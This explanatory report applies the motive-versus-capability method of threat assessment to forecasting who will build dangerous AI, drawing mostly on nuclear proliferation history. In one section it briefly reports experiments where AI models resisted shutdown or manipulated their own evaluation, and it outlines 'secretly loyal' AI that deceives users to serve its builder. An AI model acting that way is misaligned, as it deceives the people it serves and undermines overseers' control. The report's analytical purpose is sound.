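# Separating motive from capability when forecasting which actors will build dangerous AI

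## What does it mean to separate motive from capability?

Threat assessment means judging who might do serious harm and how likely they are to succeed. Analysts in defence ministries and intelligence agencies usually make two separate estimates: what an actor (a person, group, firm or state) wants to do, and what it could do if it tried. This practice goes back at least to the Cold War. Analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies, governments, criminals and terrorists have very different reasons for wanting powerful systems and means of getting them. The history of nuclear weapons shows most clearly how much the two estimates can differ.

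### Japan and Libya

Japan has the materials and the engineers for a nuclear weapon. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists a Japanese stock of 45.1 metric tons of plutonium, 9.2 of them inside the country, and a bomb takes only kilograms. *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (Defense Priorities, 2025) includes two estimates of how quickly Japan could build a weapon. A senior lawmaker close to the then prime minister told Reuters in August 2025 that it could do so in as little as six months. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at a Washington think tank, estimated that Japan could build a device small enough to fit on a missile, which is harder, within a couple of years. Yet Japan has never had a nuclear weapons programme of its own, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Japan Nuclear Overview*.

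Libya under Muammar Gaddafi was close to the reverse. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) recounts that Gaddafi wanted the bomb for three decades and spent enormous sums on equipment. Libyan scientists worked through the 1980s on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and produced nothing. Some laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it, and some stayed in its packaging because the staff feared that the unsteady electricity supply would wreck it. When Gaddafi gave up the programme in late 2003, it had never come near producing a weapon.

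Motive means an actor's reasons for building a technology and its willingness to act on them. Willingness is part of the definition because plenty of people hold violent views without acting on them. Capability means what an actor could build if it tried, given its money, people, equipment and know-how. Libya lacked the capability to build nuclear weapons. Japan lacks the motive, but it has latent capability, meaning the resources to build something it is not now trying to build. Model ability means what an AI system can do, and it is separate from the actor's capability because a weak group may well get hold of a very able model.

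Official definitions are similar. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010), in a lexicon of risk terms, defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective" and capability as the means to accomplish one. DHS also distinguishes an adversary, who may have the intent to do harm without the capability, from a threat, which has both. Under these definitions, Gaddafi's Libya was a nuclear adversary to its enemies but never a nuclear threat.

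### From a Cold War formula to a probability

Many defence analysts know the idea as the slogan "threat equals capability times intent". Helen Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traced it to a 1958 article on arms and international tension by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". The later slogan dropped "perception" and "estimated", which obscures the fact that Singer was describing how threatening one government looks to another. That judgment rests on guesses about capability and intent, and a government can be badly wrong about either.

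If perceived threat is the product of capability and intent, a state can bring it to zero by removing either one. Singer, writing about disarmament, proposed reducing capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations, but that never happened. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended when the Soviet Union fell and its hostile intent disappeared. The threat did not fall all the way to zero, though, because Russia kept a large arsenal and a later government could find new reasons to threaten others with it.

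Scholars of war use a similar pair of terms, opportunity and willingness. Harvey Starr argued in 1978 that starting a war requires both, and he later developed the idea with Benjamin Most. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* notes that most theories of international conflict nevertheless consider only one of the two. It studies an exception, power transition theory, which treats rough equality of power between two states as the opportunity and dislike of the existing order as the willingness. Opportunity is slightly broader than capability because it includes an actor's circumstances as well as its means.

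For forecasting, the most useful form of the idea is a statement about chances:

P(builds) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries)

P(tries) is the probability that an actor makes a serious attempt at the technology by some date, and it depends on motive. P(succeeds | tries) is the probability that the attempt works by that date, given that the actor makes it, and it depends on capability. Nobody builds a nuclear weapon without trying to, so the probability that an actor builds one by that date is exactly P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries).

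DHS handles attacks in the same way. In its worked example, there is a 5% chance that somebody attempts an attack, a 10% chance that the guards then fail to stop it, and a 30% chance that the security equipment fails as well. An attempted attack succeeds 3% of the time (0.1 × 0.3), so the chance of a successful attack is 0.15% (0.05 × 0.03). The 3% measures the defenders' weakness. When an actor is building something, the chance that an attempt succeeds depends mostly on the builder.

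Multiplying the chance that an actor tries by the chance that it succeeds is better than adding or averaging the two, because a near-zero chance of either makes the outcome unlikely even if the other is high. Invented but reasonable numbers for Libya in the 1980s would be a 95% chance of trying to build a nuclear bomb and a 2% chance of succeeding within the decade if it tried. Averaging gives 48.5% for Libya and 50% for a state with a 50% chance of each, which is almost a tie. Multiplying gives 1.9% and 25%, making the other state about thirteen times as likely to end up with a bomb. That is surely the right conclusion, since Gaddafi's determination could not make up for Libya's lack of technical ability.

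Errors in the small factor therefore matter most. Raising Libya's chance of success from 2% to 10%, only eight percentage points, makes the forecast five times as high, while raising its chance of trying from 95% to 100% increases the forecast by only about 5%.

Multiplying the chance that a country tries to build a bomb by the chance that it succeeds can also give the same result for countries in very different positions. If Japan had a 2% chance of trying and a 95% chance of succeeding, its overall chance would be 1.9%, the same as Libya's. But Libya would have needed engineers, working institutions and many years, while Japan would mainly need to decide to build a bomb.

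The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, uses the formula "Threat = Intent × Capability" for AI. It also cautions that the factors in the wider risk equation, which includes threat, are not independent because actors adapt, so the equation is a rule of thumb. The probability version is still valid arithmetic, but an analyst cannot estimate its two numbers separately and expect them to fit. Actors who expect to fail often don't try. DHS counts a fence as a deterrent for this reason, since it lowers an attacker's confidence of success and so the chance of an attempt. Trying also builds capability. Iraq's nuclear programme floundered for years, then began to make progress in the late 1980s after a reorganisation and purchases from Germany and elsewhere. The second factor should therefore describe the actor as it would be after a serious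 effort, with the new staff and equipment that effort would bring. An estimate based only on what it owns today can be far too low.

### Reading one estimate off the other

The commonest mistakes in this kind of forecasting come from making one estimate and letting it stand in for both.

Analysts who infer motive from capability assume that an actor will build whatever it can. The assumption is tempting because plutonium and computer chips can be counted, while motives are in people's heads. Early forecasts of which states would build nuclear weapons relied on it. Japan has a stock of plutonium, which this assumption would treat as evidence of a plan to build a bomb, but the direct evidence on motive suggests otherwise. A 1955 law restricts nuclear energy to peaceful uses, and in 1968 the parliament adopted a pledge not to make, possess or admit nuclear weapons. Japan has also joined the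 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to make them, and it relies on the American nuclear arsenal for protection. The Lowy Institute adds that in 1998 Japan accepted wider powers for international inspectors to check its civilian plants. A government secretly preparing a bomb would have had good reason to refuse.

Japan's motive could still change. NTI notes an internal debate about the country's stance in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the question is open again. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has declined to say whether the 1968 pledge will stand, according to The Standard's *Japan nuclear debate unnerves proponents of pacifism* (2026). But the current debate is mostly about questions other than whether to build a Japanese bomb. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons Between Extended Deterrence and Normative Dilemmas*, a paper from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), names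 three: whether to allow nuclear weapons on Japanese soil, whether to share American ones, and whether to build nuclear-powered ships. A politician could support all three without wanting Japan to build a weapon. Someone who tracked only Japan's plutonium would miss this debate.

The opposite mistake is to infer capability from motive, by assuming that a ruthless, rich and determined leader must be close to having a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer found that the regimes of Gaddafi and Iraq's Saddam Hussein looked efficient from outside but were often chaotic inside. The dictators were misled too, since neither understood nuclear science and their scientists reported selectively. In the autumn of 1990, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the Iraqi programme, wrongly told him that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon.

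Such regimes are not bound to fail. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. The rulers of Iraq and Libya both badly wanted the bomb, but Iraq had a much better chance of getting it. A forecaster could have seen that difference only by assessing capability separately from motive.

Both mistakes have a negative form that is easier to miss. An analyst may decide that an actor cannot build something because it has shown no interest, and so overlook a latent capability like Japan's. An analyst may also decide that a group does not want something because it plainly could not build it, which does no harm until the technology gets cheaper.

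### Three kinds of dangerous AI

Motive is always motive for some particular thing, and people could build dangerous AI of three kinds for quite different reasons.

Some AI systems would be dangerous because their builder could not reliably control them. A builder could produce one unintentionally while pursuing a very powerful system, out of ambition or fear that a rival will get there first. The Federation of American Scientists sets out the view that sufficiently powerful systems may be difficult to control even if well-intentioned people build them. It also describes how states worry about strategic advantage and technological surprise, and how firms may prioritize performance, market share or speed of release. The leading AI companies and the governments of major powers are the likeliest to have these motives, so an analyst who looks only for malicious actors will miss them.

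For a system of this kind, the equation must also include the chance that the builder cannot control the system once it exists. People disagree sharply about how large that chance is. In some experiments, AI models have resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation, but critics reply that many of these set-ups were artificial and may have prompted the behaviour. The chance of losing control also depends partly on motive, because a builder racing a rival has less reason to slow down and check.

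A weaponised system, one made or altered to do harm, requires malice, meaning a will to hurt someone. Criminals have it when they use AI to scale up fraud or break into computers, and so do terrorist groups looking for targets. Armed forces have it towards an enemy, even if they call it defence. The capability required varies enormously. A major military can embed AI in its targeting and cyber operations, while a small group can start from an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and so skip the most expensive part of the work. Because so many actors have some capability, motive narrows the list more than it does for uncontrollable systems, where nearly every leading developer already has enough motive.

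A secretly loyal system would appear to serve its users, or the public, while really advancing the power of whoever built it. The motive is a wish for power, together with a willingness to deceive. The likely suspects are people near the top of organisations that already build or control leading AI, such as an executive, a head of government, or a faction inside a security service. One person may have the motive, while the company or state provides the capability without knowing what it is for. Forecasters who treat a firm as a single actor with a single motive would miss this. A terrorist group is an unlikely suspect, because secret loyalty is of little use in a system that nobody else relies on.

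For all three kinds, four resources make up most of an actor's capability. Talent is the researchers and engineers who can design, train and adapt AI systems. Compute is the specialised computing power needed to train and run those systems. Tacit knowledge is the skill that people learn by doing the work or from others who have done it, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Libya, for example, could buy laboratory equipment but not the ability to fix it. A user base is the people and firms that regularly use an actor's products, and it brings revenue, data and reach.

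## How well did experts forecast which states would build nuclear weapons?

Officials and scholars have forecast the spread of nuclear weapons, or nuclear proliferation, since the 1940s, and most expected the number of nuclear-armed states to grow much faster than it did. Ten states have built nuclear weapons so far: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its six weapons.

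### The forecasts

In June 1957, when only three states had the bomb, American intelligence agencies issued the first in a series of joint National Intelligence Estimates on nuclear proliferation. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a collection of declassified documents, the analysts thought up to ten other states could make a few weapons and were nearly certain that a growing number would have them within a decade. They thought a Swedish bomb likely and gave Japan an even chance. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a history of such forecasts, adds that they named Canada, France and Sweden as able to build a bomb within ten years without outside help, though they thought Canada the least inclined of the three. They ranked China near the bottom. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, while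 Canada, Sweden and Japan have never built one.

The National Planning Association, an American research organisation, published a longer list in 1960. Its researchers compared countries' technology and industry and concluded that twelve could each make two to four plutonium bombs within five years. Eight were in Europe (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, France, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland and the two Germanys), and the others were Canada, China, India and Japan. Two lower tiers held countries short of either technical staff or money.

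In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, sent President Kennedy a secret memo on which states might build nuclear weapons. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces its main table. McNamara thought that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Unusually, he also graded each country's motivation, from "very low" to "high".

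A month later Kennedy warned at a press conference that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Lavoy traces the warning to McNamara's memo, but Kennedy did not mention motives. Someone who ignored the memo's column on motivation could add all nineteen countries in its table to the three that already had the bomb and get twenty-two, which is within Kennedy's range. By the end of the 1970s the real total was seven or eight, depending on when one starts counting South Africa.

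The most pessimistic forecast of the period came from the British writer Leonard Beaton. In 1966 he suggested that eight more states could acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985, and that the total number of nuclear-armed states could reach 32 by 1995, though arms control agreements might change this.

### Marking the lists

Three of the National Planning Association's twelve countries built a bomb. France had already tested one in February 1960, and China and India followed in 1964 and 1974. The twelve did not include four of the seven states that have built a bomb since the start of 1960: Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The Association had put South Africa in its bottom tier, as a country with the skills but not the money, and had left out the other three altogether.

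The list still had some predictive value. Roughly a hundred independent states existed in 1960, and a quarter of the twelve on the list went on to build a bomb, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The list failed only as a forecast of which countries would build a bomb. It was probably close to right about which ones could, since nobody doubts that Canada or Sweden could have made a plutonium bomb.

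McNamara's list of eight countries did better. Four of them, China, Israel, India and South Africa, eventually built nuclear weapons, although only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The memo's table has no row for South Africa, but it graded the other countries' motivation as follows.

| Motivation, as graded in 1963 | Countries | Built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| High | France, China | 2 of 2 |
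| Moderate to high | Israel, Egypt | 1 of 2 |
| Moderate | West Germany | 0 of 1 |
| Low or very low | Italy, Belgium, Netherlands, Canada, Switzerland, Japan, India, Brazil, Australia, Norway | 1 of 10 |
| Unclear | Sweden, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland | 0 of 4 |

Three of the five countries with at least moderate motivation built a bomb, compared with one of the ten with low motivation. France was easy to predict because it had already tested a bomb, but the pattern holds without it. The low-motivation country that built one was India, which McNamara graded "low but depends on China". China tested its first bomb the following year, so a reader who applied that condition would have raised India's grade.

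The grade for Egypt's motivation was probably correct even though Egypt never built nuclear weapons, because a motivation grade forecasts whether a state will try. President Nasser threatened to develop nuclear weapons and asked both the Soviet Union and China for them. Both refused, and Egypt gave up after losing the 1967 war with Israel. McNamara had estimated that Egypt was more than ten years away from a first test.

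The memo was most useful when its columns on capability and motivation were read together. Leaving France aside, only China and Israel were both within five years of a test and graded above "moderate" for motivation. Canada was one to two years away, closer than anyone but China, but its motivation was very low. This is only one table, and the cut-offs were chosen with hindsight. Still, the officials who drew it up had most of the information they needed for a good forecast, although the public heard only Kennedy's total.

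Beaton's longer lists did much worse. Yusuf names 24 countries on them, and only two, Pakistan and South Africa, ever built a bomb.

### Why the early forecasts were too high

Yusuf argues that early forecasters saw technology as the driving force of proliferation and gave too little weight to intent. The most pessimistic seldom distinguished between a country that could build the bomb and one that wanted or needed it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. His claim was already doubtful when he made it, because Beaton and John Maddox estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

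Beaton and Maddox's own table took the alternative approach, listing for ten countries the year in which each could build a bomb and, separately, the national mood and policy. Four showed some leaning towards nuclear weapons. China and West Germany had a "nuclear" mood, though the Germans were looking for an arrangement with their allies, and India and Israel were creating an option. All of these except West Germany built a bomb, and none of the other six countries did. Yet four years later, after the Chinese test, Beaton produced the forecast of 32. He was much more accurate when reporting what governments wanted than when projecting how far the technology would spread.

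China's nuclear test in 1964 was evidence against the technology-based view, because China was poor and most lists of likely nuclear states had rich countries at the top. Forecasters then shifted their attention to developing countries, but they kept overestimating how many would build weapons. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, including Argentina, Brazil, Libya, Spain and Taiwan. Of the ten, only Pakistan and South Africa acquired nuclear weapons.

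Like independent experts, intelligence analysts to some extent focused too much on capabilities. That tends to produce overestimates, because far more states can build a bomb than want one. Yusuf nonetheless found the intelligence estimates less pessimistic than those of the independent experts.

Experts may have forecast poorly partly because they remember the past selectively. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that they recall the surprise of each new nuclear state but neglect the more numerous surprises when states decided against the bomb. Pelopidas also blames the word "proliferation", borrowed from biology, where cells multiply by themselves. The metaphor leaves out a government's decision to build a bomb.

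### How American intelligence improved

The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963) said that political determination and strategic aims would probably matter more than wealth and technical skill in deciding which states built nuclear weapons. It listed eight countries that had the means to build a bomb within ten years, but judged that only China had started and that Israel would probably try. It estimated that Canada was one to two years from a test but had chosen not to build a bomb. It expected India to need four to five years and to remain undecided for the time being.

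*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) measures how much the analysts had improved by scoring 199 assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from seven US estimates issued between 1957 and 1966. An assessment counts as correct if the analysts gave odds above 50% to something that happened within their time frame, usually ten years, or below 50% to something that did not. Miller excluded 54 other assessments because words such as "could" and "might" made them impossible to score. To determine what had happened, Miller mainly used Singh and Way's list of which states had pursued nuclear weapons and when. The scores therefore measure how well analysts predicted which states would try to build nuclear weapons, including those that tried and failed.

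Nearly 80% of the assessments were correct, though this average obscures a jump in accuracy. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* contains two checks on the main results. One replaces Singh and Way's list with Philipp Bleek's, and the other keeps Miller's usual coding but drops assessments of process, leaving only those of outcomes. The table also shows Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

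| Coding | Correct, 1957–58 | Correct, 1960–66 | Brier, 1957–58 | Brier, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way's list | 49% | 87% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Bleek's list | 49% | 83% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Outcome assessments only | 55% | 91% | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The first row comes from adding up the appendix's raw counts. In the 1950s the analysts would have done better by answering 50% every time. From 1960 on, they forecast well on all three measures.

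Most of the gain came from fewer false positives, which here are forecasts that a state would pursue the bomb when it did not. Based on Singh and Way's list, 18 of 43 assessments (42%) were false positives in 1957–58, compared with 8 of 156 (5%) in 1960–66. The opposite error, missing a state that did pursue the bomb, hardly changed, going from 9% to 8%.

The analysts' probabilities also became better calibrated, meaning that they more closely matched how often the claims came true. Claims given 75% should come true about three times in four. Using Singh and Way's list, they came true 6 times out of 17 in 1957–58 and 25 times out of 33 in 1960–66. Claims the analysts treated as certain came true 6 times out of 14 in the first period and 29 out of 31 in the second. Miller also reports a calibration index, on which zero is perfect. Using Bleek's list, it fell from 0.188 to 0.023.

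### Did the analysts learn?

Miller attributes the jump to the agencies learning from their early failures, and documents from the time fit this explanation. After the 1958 estimate, the US Intelligence Board, which vetted the estimates, carried out a post-mortem and found that analysts were not getting the information they needed. The State Department then asked embassies for more reporting. Among countries that officials identified as intelligence targets in 1958, the Brier score improved from a very poor 0.52 to 0.065. After statistical controls, assessments of the targets became about 70 percentage points more likely to be right, compared with 14 points for other countries. This pattern is consistent with extra attention having helped, although the targets also had the most room to improve.

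Miller checks several other explanations for the improvement, including that the later estimates covered easier countries. The improvement remains, at roughly 40 percentage points, after allowing for each country's alliances, type of government, recent disputes and nuclear energy programme. It also remains when Miller compares each country only with itself. In the 1950s, analysts wrongly expected at least two nuclear efforts each from Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany, but they later judged the same seven countries much more accurately.

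Accuracy had already risen by 1960, when Eisenhower was still president. This timing counts against both the 1963 test ban treaty and Kennedy and Johnson's greater concern about proliferation as causes. New staff cannot explain much of the improvement either. Eight of the thirteen members of the board that supervised the estimates in 1958 had served in 1957, and the figure was the same in 1960, yet the share of correct assessments rose from 56% to 92%. America's first spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they mostly photographed countries other than the allies that analysts had begun to assess more accurately, and analysts can learn little about a country's plans from a photograph of its reactor.

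The analysts did not become vaguer to protect themselves, as the share of assessments too vague to score was slightly higher in the 1950s than later. Earlier assessments more often named a specific date, which made them easier to get wrong, but adjusting for this reduces the improvement in accuracy only slightly, to about 35 points.

The 199 assessments are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only seven documents, and West Germany and Japan account for 40 of them. Once analysts had decided that Japan was unlikely to build a bomb, each new estimate could repeat that answer and be counted as correct again. The best-supported finding is that analysts made one large change to their forecasts between 1958 and 1960, which turned out to be right and which they kept to. Miller also scored an estimate from 1974 and found 89% of its assessments correct, so the change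 seems to have lasted.

### Right for the right reasons

A forecaster can be right by luck, so Miller also looked at the analysts' reasoning, with Sweden as the main case. The Swedish armed forces wanted nuclear weapons and ran secret research, so the 1950s forecasts had some basis, but American officials disagreed about how much. When the embassy in Stockholm reviewed the 1958 estimate, the economics counsellor thought it exaggerated Sweden's potential, while the army attaché broadly agreed with the estimate. The covering memo objected to the estimate's "flat statement" that a Swedish bomb was likely unless disarmament made progress.

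By 1963 the analysts were assessing Sweden's ability and its intentions separately. They thought Sweden could test a device two or three years after deciding to, but noted that the government kept approaching a decision and then putting it off. They called the outcome uncertain and said it would depend largely on how far nuclear weapons spread elsewhere and what that meant for Swedish neutrality. A firm prediction that Sweden would not build the bomb would have been more impressive, but their reasoning was much better than in 1958.

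Miller compared the estimates for West Germany and Japan with what historians have since found. From 1960 the analysts correctly saw that doubts about American protection would push the West Germans to consider a bomb, and that opposition at home and fear of the Soviet reaction would hold them back. They also saw that Bonn would prefer a shared force under American leadership. But they gave too much weight to West Germany's treaty promises and did not mention American opposition until 1963.

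On Japan, the analysts rightly pointed to cost, the effect of a Chinese bomb and the appeal of relying on the United States. They also noticed that Japan could keep the technical option open without starting a weapons programme, which is more or less what it did. Their main mistake was to overrate the influence of public opposition to nuclear weapons. Miller concludes that the analysts were mostly right for the right reasons. Nearly all of those reasons concern what the two governments wanted or feared, and the analysts had few doubts about what either could build.

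### Why the verdicts differ

Yusuf's history describes a record of exaggeration and Miller's study a record of success, but they mostly examine different things. Yusuf covers six decades of forecasts by presidents, scholars, research groups and intelligence agencies, and looks at how many states would get the bomb and when. Miller covers a single series of intelligence estimates over ten years, and looks at whether each country would pursue the bomb. Kennedy's warning about what might happen is prominent in Yusuf's account but too vague to score by Miller's method. Miller also gives credit for each correct forecast that a country would not pursue the bomb, while a history of failed predictions focuses on the countries that forecasters wrongly expected to get it. The two overlap on the 1957 estimate, which both consider poor.

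Later evidence suggests that intelligence agencies now underestimate countries' nuclear progress more often than they overestimate it. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reports that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and that American and British assessments have been correct well over 90% of the time. Miller's figures show a smaller gap in the same direction, with 13 missed pursuers and 8 false alarms in 1960–66.

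*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments, describes how British intelligence predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a device five years and four months later. The British had also promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, with an exception for a simple demonstration, but they gave no warning. According to the study, agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. It also found that having more information about a country's intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate, which casts some doubt on the idea that Miller's analysts improved because they collected more.

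Individual experts seem to fall between the two records. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters had estimated how likely each of 21 possible proliferators was to test a weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. For the 25-year forecasts, the answer was yes on five of the 42 questions (12%).

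Both specialists and non-specialists overestimated proliferation, but the specialists were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Their advantage came mostly from distinguishing states that would build nuclear weapons from those that would not. This suggests that expertise helps, but the evidence is limited. Only 4 of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were specialists, and forecasters gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so many small risks became zero.

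### Iraq, twice

Analysts made both kinds of error about Iraq within about twelve years. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors checked its declared nuclear sites. Iraq misled them and did much of its weapons work elsewhere. After the war, inspectors discovered a far larger effort to enrich uranium than foreign agencies had known about. Part of it used electromagnetic separation, a 1940s method that other countries had abandoned as inefficient and that few analysts were looking for.

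Before 1991, analysts mistakenly inferred Iraq's nuclear capability from the part of it that outsiders could see. Saddam Hussein's ambition to build a bomb was well known, and a government with a strong motive to build one also has a strong motive to hide the work. Analysts should therefore have been less confident that the declared sites were the whole programme.

In 2002 and 2003 American analysts made the opposite mistake. They knew that Saddam had wanted the bomb, had hidden a programme before and was not cooperating fully with inspectors, so they inferred that he must have an active programme again. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy were centrifuge parts, but experts at the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion agreed with the Department of Energy experts about the tubes, and concluded that Iraq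 had not tried after 1991 to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons.

Where the analysts lacked evidence about capability, they relied on their view of Saddam's motive, which was partly out of date. Iraq had another reason to be evasive, since it wanted Iran to think it might still be armed. The surprise of 1991 probably made things worse, because analysts who had missed a hidden programme once were reluctant to be reassured by a lack of evidence. Some experts kept to this reasoning even after the invasion. Pelopidas recalls that when searchers found no weapons, the first reaction was to suggest that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the war.

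## Do statistical models find motive or capability the better predictor?

Statistical studies disagree about whether motive or capability better predicts which countries build nuclear weapons, largely because motive is much harder to measure. In these studies, political scientists put every country into one dataset and estimate how much each factor raised the chance of a bomb. They were trying to avoid a bias in intelligence assessments, where analysts judged countries one at a time and a strong impression of a leader could distort their estimate of what that leader's scientists had achieved.

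### How the studies work

Each row of the dataset is a country-year, meaning one country in one year, such as Sweden in 1957. For each row, researchers record whether the country had a nuclear weapons programme or a weapon, along with facts about its economy, enemies and allies. A regression then estimates how the chance of a programme or a weapon changes with each fact when the others stay the same.

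No dataset directly records how much a government wanted nuclear weapons, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable facts that should go along with wanting them. Common proxies for motive are a long-running rivalry with another state, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed ally (which should weaken the motive) and standing as a major or regional power. Capability is easier to measure, and researchers use income per person, steel production, electricity supply and the presence of trained specialists.

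It also matters which outcome a study predicts. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, whose 2004 dataset many later studies reuse, recorded separately when states explored, pursued and acquired nuclear weapons. They counted a state as exploring if it seriously considered building the weapons, and as pursuing if it took an important step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing equipment with no other use. A study of which states pursue the bomb comes close to estimating P(tries), and a study of which pursuers get it comes close to estimating P(succeeds | tries). Many studies predict only which states end up with the bomb, which mixes the two probabilities.

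### Having a programme and having a weapon

Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, treat starting a weapons programme and making a weapon as separate stages, because states have needed a programme before they could make a weapon. The 2007 article that the codebook accompanies measures latent capability with an index that gives a country one point for each of seven things: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists and engineers, specialists in electronics and explosives, production of nitric acid (used in extracting plutonium), and enough electricity.

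Jo and Gartzke found that countries with more of these assets are more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

The index is probably better at predicting which states will try than which will succeed. Governments presumably consider their chances of success, so those without engineers seldom start. States that do start are likely to have most of the specialists already, so the index does little to distinguish between them. It also misses tacit knowledge, because it records whether a country has metallurgists but not how well they work.

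Like Singh and Way before them, Jo and Gartzke found that states facing security threats are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as are states with more economic and industrial capacity. In these early studies, both motive and capability therefore had some predictive value.

### The case for capability

Kroenig (2009) argues in *Importing the Bomb* that the spread of nuclear weapons depends more on which states can get them than on which states want them. The study covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, during which nine states acquired the bomb. It adds a source of capability that earlier statistical work had left out. Kroenig calls this sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning foreign help with designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help in building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Israel, for example, had little more than a small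 research reactor in 1958. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists, and by 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon.

Kroenig's models estimate how much each factor multiplies a state's yearly risk of acquiring the bomb. The table shows these multipliers, converted from the published coefficients, with their 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

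| Factor | All states | Range | States with a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capacity above a threshold | 31 | 14 to 66 | 26 |
| Sensitive nuclear assistance | 8 | 2 to 28 | 4 |
| A long-running rival | 11 | 0.7 to 158 | 5 |
| A nuclear-armed ally | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.3 | 0.4 |

Kroenig reads these results as strong support for capability and modest support for motive. But the estimated effect of having a rival is larger than that of foreign help. It is also less certain, since the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall in risk to a 158-fold rise. The study therefore shows that capability predicts which states get the bomb more consistently than the available proxies for motive, but it leaves open whether motive matters less.

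The last column covers only the 18 countries that had programmes. Among them, rivals and allies appear to matter less, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no effect. This is the expected result if motive mainly affects whether a state starts a programme. States with programmes have already shown that they want the bomb enough to try, so they differ less in motive than states in general do.

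The result for foreign help is fragile. In the data, only China, Israel and Pakistan received sensitive assistance and then acquired a weapon, and the effect loses statistical significance if any two of them are dropped. Foreign help is also a doubtful measure of pure capability. Kroenig found in related work that states are more likely to help a country that shares an enemy with them, so recipients tend to have a reason to want the bomb. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar non-recipients, and the estimated effect grew. But that method can match countries only on measured traits such as wealth and rivalries, so it can't correct for unmeasured differences in ambition.

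### Nuclear power without the bomb

If capability were the main cause of proliferation, nuclear power programmes should have led more countries to build nuclear weapons, because they train nuclear engineers, produce plutonium in their reactors and give governments an excuse to buy sensitive equipment. Miller, the political scientist who later scored the American intelligence estimates, tested this prediction in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

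Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states ran or began building power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Only five states, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan, began nuclear power programs before they pursued weapons, and only Argentina had a working reactor when it began pursuing them.

From 1954 to 2000, a country with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for other countries. These rates come from only four starts in 780 country-years and eleven in 5,418. After Miller controlled for income and industry, countries with nuclear power had 40% higher odds of starting a programme, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven in the same model.

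Miller's explanation is that nuclear power makes building a weapon technically easier but politically harder. Foreign suppliers and inspectors can see more of a country's nuclear activity, and most power programmes need imported fuel that other governments can cut off. The United States imposed sanctions on states pursuing the bomb in 29% of the years when those states had an energy programme and in 9% of the years when they did not.

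Dependence on American nuclear supplies can reduce a country's motive to build weapons, as in Taiwan. At a 1977 meeting, most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands about their nuclear work, because reactors would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned since the 1940s to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear energy, but it came to depend on American technology instead, which gave the United States a way to dissuade it from building them.

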